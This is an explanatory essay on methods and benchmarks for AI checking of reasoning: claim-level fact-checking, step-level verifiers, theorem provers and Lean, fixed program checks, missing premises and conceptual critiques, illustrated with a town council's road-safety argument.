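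**Is it a fair use of the source?** An answer can cite a real and relevant source and still exaggerate what it shows. If the Millbrook report attributed part of the fall to a new bypass, an answer that quoted the 30% and left out the bypass would misuse the report. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six AI systems on a related problem. The systems received a set of papers and had to judge whether earlier work had already addressed a research question. They claimed 38 times that a paper came close to doing so, and independent checks rejected 26 of those claims. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 wrong ones but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a system can catch many of its own exaggerations in a separate check.

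People also disagree about what counts as exaggeration. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), AI judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims. One judge, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims that an annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

### FActScore, SAFE and newer systems

The procedure became popular through FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. FActScore splits a long text into small claims and reports the share that a reference source, such as Wikipedia, supports. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, which runs a series of Google searches for each claim and judges the claim from the extracts in the results. Jain and colleagues drew on SAFE for their checker. VeriScore (2024) skips statements that nobody could verify. After each search, FIRE (2025) either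 gives a verdict or searches again.

These methods suit simple facts. Huang and colleagues tested them on 621 harder sentences, taken from AI-written research reports in five specialist fields. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model for all three, VeriScore was right 52.5% of the time, SAFE 55.9% and FIRE 58.5%. Roughly 60% of the sentences were supported, so a checker that accepted everything would have done at least as well. The main problem was missed evidence. SAFE recognized only 41% of the supported sentences, because the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a document rather than contained in one extract.

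Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, checks each sentence whole and reads the full report for context. It retrieves documents, summarizes them, and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. Its accuracy was 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5, and newer models may do better. This process costs $1.16 per sentence with GPT-4.1, or more than $300 for a report with 300 claims. Checking related sentences in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per sentence, but also lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

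The human standard for such a test is hard to establish. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid among the other sentences some that were already known to be right or wrong. Most of these contained planted errors. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden sentences correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI checkers, accepting a change only when the checker's argument was better, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%.

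The specialists' revised judgements became the answer key for most of the test. But two of the three checkers whose arguments they reviewed were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which probably helps its score. DeepFact-Eval also scored 84.6% on SciFact and 82.0% on Factcheck-Bench, two older tests. Huang and colleagues re-examined cases where it disagreed with the official answers, concluded that many of those answers were wrong or unclear, and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. Since they reviewed only the disagreements, the review could raise the score but not lower it, because any case where the checker and the answer key shared a mistake still counted as correct.

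## How does an assistant find a gap in an argument?

Fact-checking can correct the council's figures, but it can't show whether the conclusion follows from them. Checking only the conclusion can't show this either. If lower limits do save lives, an assistant that checked only that claim would approve the answer, and the council would believe that one town's figures had proved it.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example from arithmetic. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. It should have used 0.15, and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel out and the answer is right. A user who checked only the answer might reuse the method and get the next percentage wrong.

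Estimates of how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning vary widely. Advani had AI judges score the reasoning steps of three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first wrong step in solutions by 12 open models. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad problems contained a wrong step.

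Both studies used the same collection of grade-school problems, on which Advani's average was 55%, but they tested different models and applied different standards. Advani called reasoning flawed if its steps averaged below 0.8 out of 1, so a few half-marks were enough to make it count as flawed. In *ProcessBench*, three experts had to agree on where a solution went wrong. Their figures are probably the better guide, and suggest that hidden errors are rare in easy problems and common in hard ones. Current models are much stronger than the ones in either study.

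Often there is no final answer to check. A proof consists of its steps, and there is no answer key for whether the council should lower its limit.

### Checking each step

The most direct method is to ask a model whether each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and to report the first step that doesn't. Developers can prompt a general model to do this or train a smaller one to score steps. They call the trained version a process reward model because they also use its scores as rewards to train other models.

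*PRO-Step* (2026) credits Hunter Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking steps independently improves mathematical reasoning. Their 2023 paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* came with PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on individual steps. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a labelling procedure in which people find the first serious error in a solution. The steps before it count as correct and the rest as incorrect.

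Human labels are expensive, so a system called Math-Shepherd instead labels each step by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right final answer. A bad step that happens to lead to the right answer therefore gets a good label. In results collected in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), Math-Shepherd scores 31.5 out of 100 on *ProcessBench*, and a model of the same size trained on PRM800K scores 56.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

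*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions, and a checker must identify the first wrong step in each or say that there is none. In one solution, the goal is to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, then uses a false rule, that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), to get −28°. The next step, that cos(−28°) equals cos 28°, is valid but starts from a wrong value. People could disagree about whether that step is correct, so a checker only has to find the first error. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a checker that approves everything scores zero.

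The best step scorer that Zhang and colleagues trained gets 75.8, higher than the other trained scorers in their comparison. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, gets 87.9 with only a prompt. Trained scorers can be small and take little compute to run, but a strong general model may still be the better checker. A general model can also explain its objection, which helps a user more than a number does. Some newer step scorers, including the one from Zhang and colleagues, also write out their reasons before giving a verdict.

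High scores on *ProcessBench* don't carry over to harder material. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' solutions to recent, open-ended mathematics problems. One trained scorer got 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. They deliberately kept proofs that were hard for an AI checker to judge. The last column below gives a stricter score that also counts whether the model's explanation matched the experts' analysis.

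| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs, counting the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 almost never rejected a good proof, but it accepted most of the bad ones. GPT-5.5 would be better for a user who wants to find gaps, though it would raise more false alarms. Even GPT-5.5 often rejected a bad proof without identifying what the experts had found wrong with it, which could send the user to the wrong step. Newer models may do better on all three measures.

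Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker, which reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. Majority voting, which Jain and colleagues used for facts, would ignore a flaw found in only one or two readings. The stricter rule rejects the proof in that case, but it also rejects a sound proof if even one reading produces a false alarm.

### Where the error began

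The first step that looks wrong may not be the source of the error. Suppose a medical argument rests on an early assumption that a patient's chest pain comes from the heart. The assumption looks reasonable at first, but several steps later a test result doesn't fit. A checker that reads only forwards will treat the test result as the error.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, check both whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support what comes next. When the two checks disagree, their system examines that part in more detail. It then lists the steps that might be the source of the inconsistency, rewrites each one, and tests whether the rewrite removes it. With one model, the system located 40% of errors in medical reasoning, compared with 28% for a forward-only method. However, it passed 71% of sound arguments, compared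 with 82% for the forward-only method.

Reading ahead can also prevent false alarms. A model may try an idea, drop it and get back on track, and a checker that hasn't seen the later steps will report the abandoned idea as an error. In an analysis by Zhang and colleagues, showing the checker the later steps cut the share of cases where it picked the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%.

Showing a model one step at a time may also help it find gaps. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) found that models often write proofs containing bad inferences that they reject when shown those inferences alone. An assistant may therefore catch some gaps even if it runs on the same model that wrote the answer.

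### Translating the argument into logic

All of these checkers rely on a model's judgment of whether a step follows. A theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, can check this exactly if the argument is written in a formal language. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called MATP, which uses GPT-4o to translate an argument into a formal language and a prover called Vampire to test it.

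One of their examples is a puzzle about animals. The puzzle's premises support the first two steps of GPT-4o's answer, but not the third:

1. The tiger eats the dog.
2. If someone eats the dog, then the dog needs the bear.
3. The dog eats the dog.
4. The dog needs the bear.

MATP turns each sentence into first-order logic, a notation for objects, their properties and relations, and words such as "if", "not" and "every". Step 1 becomes something like *eats(tiger, dog)*, and step 2 says that for every *x*, if *eats(x, dog)* then *needs(dog, bear)*. To test a step, Vampire assumes that the puzzle's premises are true and the step is false, then searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the step follows from the premises. It also tests whether the premises contradict the step. For "the dog eats the dog", neither test succeeds, so MATP labels the step "unknown". The other steps follow from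 the premises, and MATP confirms that together they prove the conclusion. The answer is right, and the user can delete the unsupported step without breaking the proof.

MATP checks each step against the puzzle's premises, not against the steps before it, so it accepts a step that follows from the premises even when the answer leaves out the steps in between. Zheng, Li and colleagues found skipped steps even in some answers that MATP put in its highest category.

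MATP was run on 10,830 answers by ten models, and people labeled the steps in a sample of 600. Out of 100, MATP scored 94 and 91 on two sets of artificial puzzles and 84 on FOLIO, a set written in more natural English. GPT-4o, prompted to judge the steps itself, scored between 45 and 49, though current models would make a stronger comparison.

The weak point is the translation. MATP failed to analyse about 1% of answers to the artificial puzzles and 32% of answers to FOLIO problems. In one FOLIO problem, a model's answer included the correct step that a pet dog is a type of pet. GPT-4o translated this as "every dog is a pet", which the premises don't support, so MATP wrongly reported a gap. In other cases, the translation left out a fact or got "either … or" wrong.

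Two features of the test also make MATP look more useful than it would be to the council. First, if Vampire's result for the conclusion contradicts the known right answer, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to three attempts. The council has no known right answer. Second, MATP removes hedged sentences, such as ones containing "possible", before it starts, and such sentences are common in arguments about policy.

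### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Proof assistants such as Lean apply the same idea to mathematics. A person or an AI writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. An accepted proof has no logical gaps, so the reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. The kernel could contain a bug, but a bigger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the user meant.

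Suppose a proof argues that a number is even and therefore divisible by 4. That step is wrong, since 6 is even but not divisible by 4. If the translator reverses the step by mistake, Lean gets the claim that a number divisible by 4 is even, and proves it. The user then has a guaranteed proof of a true statement, and the original false step seems to have passed.

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a written proof into small steps, states what each step has to establish, and translates the suspicious ones into Lean. A separate check compares each translation with the original, looking for dropped assumptions, changed objects and reversed implications. Only translations that pass this check go to the prover. If the prover fails to prove a step, the system treats the result as inconclusive, because the prover may have run out of time.

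GPT-5.4 alone correctly identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 72.3% of 350 proofs in algebra and number theory. The whole system did so in 81.4%. When the researchers loosened the check on translations, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 alone. Lean's results therefore helped only when the system first checked that Lean was proving the right statement. That check relies on a model's judgement, so the system as a whole doesn't have Lean's guarantee.

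Splitting the proof mattered even more, as accuracy fell to 60.9% without it. One reason is that a strong prover can skip over a bad step. If a proof goes from A to B and from B to C, Lean may prove C from A by another route, which shows that the conclusion is right but not that the written argument works.

### Cheap fixed checks

An ordinary program can test for some faults without a model or a prover. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, compared the two approaches on argument graphs, which are diagrams of claims with links showing which ones support or attack others. They took graphs of 112 short texts and planted defects such as a missing field, a link to a claim that doesn't exist, or a circle in which a claim ends up supporting itself.

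An AI reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, found 96% to 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of three runs. It also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and on about 6% of them its verdict differed between identical runs. It typically took 2.8 seconds. The fixed program took about a millisecond, found every defect and raised no false alarms. Its perfect score is expected because it tests for exactly these defects. The graphs were also small, with three to ten claims each.

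Bąba and Chudziak conclude that fixed checks should run first, and that a model should review only what those checks can't resolve. Most logical gaps need the model's review, because a fixed check can detect that a premise is linked to a conclusion but not whether the premise supports it. Circular reasoning is the exception, because a fixed check can detect a loop in the links.

Fixed checks are also fast enough to run while a model is still writing. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) use a program that picks out each finished equation, replaces the variables with numbers, and compares the two sides. This takes 22 to 25 milliseconds. If the sides differ, the program stops the model, deletes anything written after the faulty step, adds a note that the step is wrong, and lets the model continue.

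On 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, a program that interrupts a model when it detects a fault raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points, with the best model going from 62.4% to 68.0%. The program detected a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, depending on the model. It interrupted the best model in 53% of its answers, although only about 38% of that model's unchecked answers were wrong. Some of the extra interruptions may have caught slips that the model would have repaired anyway, and others were probably false alarms. For example, √(x²) = x fails when x is negative, but flagging it would be a false alarm in a problem that says x is positive.

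The program tests each equation without using the question or the earlier steps. Elimelech and colleagues point out that it therefore can't detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a correct calculation based on a mistaken premise.

### The premise behind "so the limit halved deaths"

To see what these methods would do for the council, we first need the premise that its sentence leaves out. The effect of the limit is the difference between the deaths that happened and the deaths that would have happened without it. If 10 people died, the limit halved deaths only if 20 would have died otherwise. The missing premise is therefore:

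> "Without the new limit, the town would have had 20 deaths again."

The premise that deaths would have stayed at 20 without the limit is weaker than the premise that nothing else changed, since a new bypass and heavier traffic might have cancelled each other out. Once a fact-checker corrects the number of deaths with the limit from 10 to 14, the claim that the limit halved deaths needs a much less plausible premise, that deaths would have risen to 28 without it. The smaller claim that the limit cut deaths by 30% still needs the original premise.

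The table shows the result we would expect from each method, given how it works.

| Method | Expected result | How it could miss the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A model checks each step | It reports that something else might explain the fall | It fills in the premise without mentioning it |
| Translation and a theorem prover | "Unknown", because the figures neither prove the causal claim nor rule it out | The translation says only that deaths halved after the change |
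| Lean | No proof of the causal claim, which is inconclusive | Lean proves a statement about the figures alone |
| Argument-graph program | The argument passes, because the links are in order | No rule asks about other causes |
| Equation check | The sum passes, because 10 is half of 20 | Causes don't appear in equations |

A careful translation would expose the gap even if nobody thought of a bypass. But from the result "unknown", the council would learn only that something is missing. A model could suggest the missing premise and a reason to doubt it. The prover could then confirm that the premise would complete the argument, but someone would still have to find out whether the premise is true.

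The argument-graph program could help if its designers gave it a suitable rule, such as requiring every causal claim to list at least one other possible cause. The program would then report any claim with an empty list, but it couldn't tell whether the listed causes were sensible. In Bąba and Chudziak's study, the program never found an error in a field with a fixed list of permitted values. But the designers had set no such list for the argument-type field, and the AI entered invalid labels there in 24 of the 112 graphs.

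### Deciding which missing premises matter

Park and colleagues found that people and models miss omissions more often than contradictions, which are visible in the text. Models that score each step of reasoning have the same weakness. On PRMBench, a test of such scorers, the best model that Zhang and colleagues trained scored 76.1 for detecting inconsistent steps and 65.9 for detecting missing conditions. Three general models in their comparison had larger gaps, of about 15 to 24 points.

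Logicians call an argument with unstated premises an enthymeme. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) formally defines an enthymeme as an argument whose set of stated premises, P, does not by itself entail its conclusion, c. Completing the argument means finding a set of additional premises, Δ, that entails c when combined with P. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system that has a language model suggest the additional premises, then uses logic to test whether the conclusion follows.

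Finding the missing premise is difficult because you can make any argument valid, however bad it is, by adding a sentence that links its premises to its conclusion. For the council's argument, that sentence is "If deaths fell after the limit changed, then the limit caused the fall." An assistant can use logic to test whether a premise would fill the gap, but not whether the author meant it or whether anyone should believe it.

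Almost all everyday arguments are also incomplete by this definition. The council's sentence assumes that the town counted deaths in the same way both years, that its population didn't collapse, and that the first year was typical. Zheng, Li and colleagues found that a prover may even need an explicit premise that "low" means "not high". If an assistant reported every omission, the important one would be hard to notice, so it has to judge which premises are open to doubt and how much the conclusion depends on them.

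The council should check whether the first year was typical. If the town averaged 17 deaths a year, the deaths were independent, and the risk never changed, two consecutive years would still differ by six or more deaths about a third of the time. A fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance, so the council should ask for figures from several earlier years. The assumption about population is just as necessary to the argument, but few people would doubt it.

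Mathematicians make similar judgements when they read proofs. Kong and colleagues had their experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often easy to fix, while a later one ruins the argument. The experts marked errors as fatal or recoverable, and some of the recoverable ones needed only a little more justification.

Even experts don't fully agree on how serious a gap is. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems, and two experts graded each of the 48 results from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. Unlike the council's argument, these problems had a marking scheme that set out how many points each part was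 worth.

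## Can an assistant recognise a confused concept?

The other sentence in the council's answer has no missing premise. It defines a safe street as one where people feel secure, so the streets are safe because residents now feel secure. A fact-checker could confirm with a survey that residents feel secure, and a theorem prover would accept the inference because the definition is one of the premises. But the council would still have the wrong answer, because it asked about deaths and injuries.

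Conceptual confusion is the hardest kind of fault to check because no source or proof will settle it. An assistant can catch it here only by noticing that the definition doesn't fit the question. A dictionary wouldn't help much, since people use "safe" in both senses. A councillor might even defend the definition by arguing that frightened people stay indoors and the town should care about that too.

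Cooper and colleagues call such questions conceptual. These questions have no known right answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, but people can make progress by debating arguments. Cooper and colleagues contend that the arguments are easier to judge than the conclusions. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments are important. Similarly, two councillors could disagree about whether residents' fears are a safety problem and still agree that the AI's argument is bad, because a survey of feelings can't show that fewer people were hurt.

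The strength of an objection also depends on context. One of their examples concerns utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that does the most good overall. The objection that the theory struggles with infinite amounts of good is reasonable against a general statement of it, but nearly irrelevant if its defender has limited it to finite cases. Similarly, "feeling secure isn't the same as being safe" is a strong objection if the council asked about injuries, but pointless if it asked how residents feel. An assistant that sees only the answer can't tell these cases apart.

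### Checking a definition

Sometimes a document or setting fixes what a word means. Contracts define their terms, and in many online games a "tank" is a player who takes hits to protect the group. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports that, on one set of artificial questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 70% correctly without the definition and 97% with it. If a statute defined "safe" by the number of casualties, the council should give the assistant that definition along with the answer.

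A model that isn't given a definition has to rely on what it learned in training. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) tested how well this works in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and used a program to make a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping important words for related ones. They asked models whether each definition was correct.

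| Model | Correct definitions accepted | False definitions rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6% | 63.0% | 37.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 94.4% | 32.2 points |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2% | 96.1% | 29.3 points |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 89.6% | 22.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 92.1% | 14.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3% | 96.2% | 12.5 points |

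The last column shows the share of false definitions a model rejected minus the share of correct ones it rejected, because a model could catch every false definition by rejecting everything. Most of the models rejected nearly everything. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest detection rate but was the worst at telling false definitions from correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest detection rate and was the best at telling them apart.

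The models' reasons for rejecting correct definitions were usually bad. Ejaz and colleagues read 50 such explanations per model, and for every model except GPT-5.2 with reasoning, at least 86% rested on a misreading or an invented fault. A user who doesn't know the subject would have trouble dismissing these objections. Explanations from GPT-5.2 with reasoning more often made an accurate point but faulted the definition for leaving out detail it didn't need.

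Deleted phrases were harder to catch than swapped words, just as missing steps are harder to catch than contradictions. Opus 4.6 rejected 83% of the definitions with swapped words and 48% of those with a deleted phrase. In some cases the models filled in the missing information without noting that it was missing. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs in a primary element, and the false version left out "in a primary element". GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted this version and explained it as if the phrase were still there. Opus 4.6 did something similar with a definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, that no longer specified where the data goes. A model that knows a subject can therefore miss a gap that would mislead a user who knows less.

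Some deletions do little damage. Under one false definition, a computer system is "conversational" if the interaction resembles a human dialogue; the deleted words specified that the interaction is between the user and the system. Ejaz and colleagues concede that people would probably struggle to spot this omission too, and some readers would accept the shorter version. The study also used only one prompt, and newer models may do better.

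### Testing a definition on cases

People usually attack a definition by finding a case it gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying one's debts. Socrates asks about a friend who lends you a weapon, goes mad, and wants it back. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models look for counterexamples like this in *The Counterexample Game*. They started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend" and "to lie". One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated.

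The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. On average, they accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%. Individual judges disagreed with Opus 108 times, and in 96 of these cases the judge rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

Everyone accepted one counterexample to the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, in which a professional poker player is stressed and not enjoying the game, but poker is still a game. Four of the five people rejected a later counterexample about children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. They said this isn't a game, so it couldn't show that the definition was too narrow. Opus accepted the counterexample and appealed to what developmental psychologists and game theorists say. Under Cooper and colleagues' rules for rating critiques, an appeal to authority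 adds nothing to a critique's strength.

The people didn't agree closely with one another either. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with each person, so it agreed with them about as much as they agreed with each other. Its main fault seems to be leniency, perhaps partly because it was judging its own work. The study can't rule that out because no other model judged the same 60 items.

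In the council's case, a street that feels secure but where cars regularly hit children is a good counterexample to the AI's definition. A nervous resident who feels insecure on every street is a bad one, because the definition refers to people in general and one unusual person doesn't refute it. An assistant as lenient as Opus 4.5 was could give the council both counterexamples, and the council would have to work out which one matters.

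More rounds didn't help. When three models from different companies took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Opus's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. The models tended to keep adding exceptions to the definitions, and by the end most of these were responses to unsound objections. An assistant would probably do better to offer its best one or two counterexamples and then stop.

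### Naming the fallacy

An assistant could also name the type of mistake, for instance by labelling the shift in "safe" as equivocation. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) included several tests of this skill in *ArgBench*, a collection of 46 tasks about arguments. They report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Among three open models that they examined in detail, the best scores were:

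- 0.87 for recognising personal attacks in an online forum
- 0.51 for choosing which of 13 fallacies a sentence contains
- 0.13 for finding and naming the fallacies in election debates

The score on debates is low partly because a model got credit only if it picked out exactly the same stretch of text as the human annotators. Some models also ran out of space before finishing their reasoning, in which case the researchers gave them a random label. This happened to one model on 78% of the reasoning tasks when it had to think step by step. The models are old by now, and the strongest in the benchmark was GPT-4.1.

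The labels can also be disputed. One sentence in the test is an argument that right and wrong must be objective, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The official label is "appeal to emotion". Llama 3.3 called it a false dilemma, since some moral theories condemn torture without treating morality as objective. The benchmark counts this as an error, but the criticism is fair and would help a reader more than the official label. In general, the name of a fallacy doesn't explain what is wrong with a particular argument. If an assistant reports only "equivocation", a councillor still has to work out which word changed its meaning and why that affects the conclusion.

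### Telling good critiques from bad ones

Models can therefore produce many complaints about concepts, but many are wrong, and an assistant needs a way to decide which are worth the user's time. Critics of computer code can be tested against known bugs. Conceptual critiques have no answer key, so Cooper and colleagues built their dataset as a substitute. Each entry pairs a position with a critique of it, and the experts rate the critique on centrality, strength and five other scales.

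This example shows how the scales work. The position is the AI's sentence about secure residents, and a hypothetical critic writes, "A street can feel secure while cars regularly hit children there, so feeling secure doesn't make it safe. Road safety is a complex and nuanced issue." The ratings below are invented.

| Scale | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the attacked point matters to the position | 1 |
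| Strength | How well the attack succeeds | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0.3 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 |
| Overall | Its quality, starting from centrality times strength | 0.85 |

The remark about complexity counts as dead weight because it names no particular complexity. Because the scales are separate, a true but irrelevant critique such as "The answer doesn't name the residents" would get full marks for correctness and almost nothing overall. When a position is ambiguous, raters mainly use the plausible reading under which the critique does worst, so a critic gains little by attacking a version that the author may not have meant.

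One example in the dataset concerns the view that purely factual statements can never prove a moral conclusion, or that no "ought" follows from an "is". The position claims to refute this view with the following argument:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts rated its strength 0, 0 and 0.1, and its overall quality 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true even if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone. A second critique is that, for the argument to work, premise 2 has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique full marks for strength and between 0.95 and 1 for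 overall quality.

Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1 at 0.9 for strength and 0.9 overall, calling it "focused" and "devastating". Its explanation described the premise as grammatically a description but with hidden moral content. This rating was one of the model's largest mistakes in the dataset. Both critiques conclude that the argument fails, so a judge could not distinguish them by their conclusions alone.

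Opus 4 confused reporting a belief with endorsing it, and the council's answer contains a similar confusion. "Residents feel that the streets are safe" describes what residents feel, so it can be true even if the streets are dangerous. A model that misses this difference in a philosophical puzzle may also miss it in a planning document.

Extended reasoning did little to prevent such mistakes. Cooper and colleagues found only small differences, in both directions, between models with and without it. They suspect that developers train it mainly on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to verify, and that the training doesn't carry over. Showing a model some rated examples first made it reason more thoroughly and prevented some of the errors.

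### Relying on one expert

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 rated critiques in the 2025 paper, and all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 release, which covers 560 positions. One objection is that a model with a high score may only have learned to agree with Cooper.

Other experts rated some of the same critiques without seeing Cooper's ratings, which gives a way to test this. The table shows the average difference across the scales between each expert's ratings and Cooper's first ratings, with 0 meaning they were identical. GPT-5 was the best model in the 2025 paper.

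| Expert | Critiques in common | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |

Each expert's ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, so the ratings don't just reflect one person's taste. In a further test, four experts rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then discussed the results for seven or eight hours, with instructions to change a rating only because of a point about the argument itself. Their distances from the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. The average includes each expert's own ratings, which makes the experts' distances slightly smaller.

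The experts still disagreed about some cases that depend on intuition. One example is a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce freedom because only interference by other people can make someone unfree. In the critique's example, one person is born without legs and another has their legs removed at birth by the government. According to the critique, the two are equally unable to walk, so it would be odd to call only one of them unfree. Four experts rated the critique's strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83. Like the critique of "safe", it tests a definition on a case, and its strength depends on the reader's intuition about that case.

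Large disagreements most often came from different interpretations of a text or different views about how much detail a refutation needs, and less often from different intuitions. Discussion resolved most of them, leaving only three.

This answers much of the objection, but the experts worked on the same project and may share assumptions that other philosophers, or town councillors, would reject. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. The blind first ratings are better evidence than the final ones, since people who talk for eight hours may persuade each other of the same mistake.

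### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combined the dataset with two other tests into a single score. The rated arguments, which they call LMCA, make up 60% of the index. According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

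Another 20% comes from ACCoRD, a consistency test that puts related questions to separate copies of a model and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, the probability of A must be at least as high as the probability of both A and B. If one copy gives a 40% chance that feeling secure is part of being safe, and another gives a 50% chance that this is true and the council should also survey residents every year, at least one answer is wrong. The index uses 567 of these checks, all reviewed by people. A model can pass them and still be wrong, since one that answered 50% to every question would never break the rule about A and B.

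The remaining 20% comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory in unusual situations, such as interacting with a near copy of oneself. Random guessing would get 40% of them right, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%, so this part no longer does much to distinguish the best models. It also has little to do with the council's problem.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score in August 2026, at 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. A perfect score isn't realistic because the experts' ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would get about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other two tests, which gives a ceiling of 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year. They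 built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.

The index measures how well a model judges existing critiques. An assistant that checks reasoning also has to write critiques, and the researchers hope to add a test of that later. The index also doesn't show whether a person who reads a model's critiques reaches a better view of the question.

### Training a judge

The expert ratings can also serve as training material. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers asked the model to rate each critique with one digit from 0 to 9 and no written reasoning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, so they averaged the ten digits, weighting each by its probability. This gives the same rating every time and makes repeated runs unnecessary.

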